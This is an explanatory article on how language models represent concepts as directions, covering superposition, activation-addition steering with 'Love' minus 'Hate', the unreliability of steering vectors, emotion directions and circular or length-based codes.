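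If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, A and C occur together only 1% of the time. The network can therefore gain three features while making only occasional errors. This works much better in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network with far more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

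These small networks prove that superposition can happen, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis for large language models. The explanation from coordinates doesn't depend on superposition, because even a model with few features could represent sentiment in a direction that combines many coordinates.

### Steering with "Love" minus "Hate"

Tigges and colleagues needed a set of adjectives to find their direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to change a model's output. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and records the hidden states at one layer. It multiplies the difference by a number c and adds the result to the hidden states at the same layer while the model processes another prompt:

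h + c × (h_Love − h_Hate)

The remaining layers then run as usual. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Activation addition uses the offset in the same way as the 2013 analogies, which added a* − a to b. 3CosAdd searched for the word nearest the sum, whereas in activation addition the rest of the network turns the sum into text. If the offset is too weak, the steered model writes what it would have written anyway, and the attempt counts as a failure. 3CosAdd can succeed even when the offset is too weak to move the sum far from b, because it excludes the input words, including b, from its answers.

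Without a nearest-word search, researchers need another way to evaluate the output. Turner and colleagues had models continue 1,000 IMDB reviews with the opposite sentiment and scored the results with a trained classifier. Activation addition had the highest success rate at turning negative reviews positive. One other method did better in the opposite direction, but its text was much less fluent.

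The method also lets researchers tune c and the layer, whereas 3CosAdd always adds the offset at its full length to a fixed vector. Stronger effects can also make the text less fluent. When Turner and colleagues steered Meta's OPT model away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

### Does the same direction work elsewhere?

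One pair of prompts gives a noisy offset, since *love* and *hate* differ in more than sentiment. Later methods therefore often average the offset over many examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested how much the wording of those examples matters. For each dataset and prompt style, it computed a steering vector from 250 examples and evaluated it on 500. Averaged over the datasets, every style moved the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly best.

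A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still be a poor way to control any particular answer. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), between 29% and 43% of individual examples moved in the direction opposite to the one intended, depending on the style of prompt. The size of the effect also varied greatly between datasets.

The 2025 experiments also compared vectors computed from the same examples with different prompts. Their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well. Each vector may contain the same useful part plus a large part specific to the prompt. If so, by the same arithmetic as for word-pair offsets, a cosine of 0.07 would mean that the shared part makes up only 7% of the vectors' squared length. Alternatively, several different directions may produce the same behaviour. The similar success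 rates fit both explanations, so they aren't good evidence that a concept has a single direction.

Further training can also change a model's direction for a concept. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each version, a single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the two versions' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. A researcher who reused the original model's direction on the further-trained version would therefore measure or steer partly along the wrong direction.

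This experiment used one model and 400 questions, and it was about question types rather than sentiment. A classifier based only on the words in the questions was 96% accurate, so the direction may largely reflect vocabulary. The change of angle is still informative because Nabi computed both directions from the same questions.

### Emotion directions in newer models

Recent work has moved from positive and negative sentiment to particular emotions. According to Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry of Google’s AI Models*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude has internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. These representations lie along an axis from positive to negative, and steering with them can change Claude's behaviour.

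*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that subtracting averages produced distinct directions for different emotions in small models, but these were not organised from positive to negative. Steering a Qwen model with the emotion vectors also made Chinese words more likely, so the vectors affected more than emotion.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering along an axis between joy and anger. Three raters who didn't know which way each text had been steered all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but became garbled profanity when steered towards anger. If the model stored emotion as a position on a line, we might expect equal steps in both directions to work about equally well. Steering towards anger may have worked less well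 because the same size of step took the hidden states further outside their normal range.

Researchers also have to decide how much unrelated information to remove from a direction before using it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) extracts eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled texts, then makes a second version of each by removing patterns common in neutral text. It tests both versions because removing these patterns may also remove information about sentiment.

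### Circles and lengths

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. They also cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found that recurrent networks called GRUs use concentric layers to represent a token's position in a sequence. In such a code, both the length and the direction of a vector carry information.

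Comparing only two months couldn't reveal the circle, because any two points lie on a line. We need at least a third to see the curve. Put January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). If we test only January and July, the arrangement looks linear. A cut-off on the first coordinate separates them, and adding the offset (−2, 0) to January gives July exactly. But this axis can't distinguish April from October, since both score 0. Adding the same offset to April gives (−2, 1), which is closer to July than to October, the month opposite April.

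A code based on length is even easier to miss. Suppose a network stores one word as (1, 0) in first position and (0.5, 0) in second position, and another word as (−1, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The vector's length gives the position, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate the two positions, because both second-position vectors lie between the two first-position ones. The difference between the average vectors for the two positions is zero. The standard analogy test couldn't detect such a code either, because it uses cosine, which ignores length. Mikolov's and Bolukbasi's groups scaled every vector to length 1, which would make each word's two vectors identical.

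Experiments with male–female or positive–negative contrasts don't include values arranged in a cycle or a sequence, so we can learn little from their success about how networks represent such values. How strongly circular representations count against the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on what we call a feature. When months are arranged in a circle, the month as a whole doesn't lie along one direction, but a linear readout can recover each of the circle's two coordinates. Elhage and colleagues similarly say that some representations that seem non-linear can be seen as linear ones with more exotic features.

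Sentiment may need more than one direction. Tigges and colleagues found another direction that distinguishes emotionally charged words from neutral ones. Suppose each word has two coordinates, charge and then sentiment, with a positive word at (1, 1), a negative word at (1, −1) and a neutral word at (0, 0). The midpoint between the positive and negative words is (1, 0), so the neutral word is not halfway between them. Subtracting the negative word from the positive one cancels their shared charge and leaves (0, 2).
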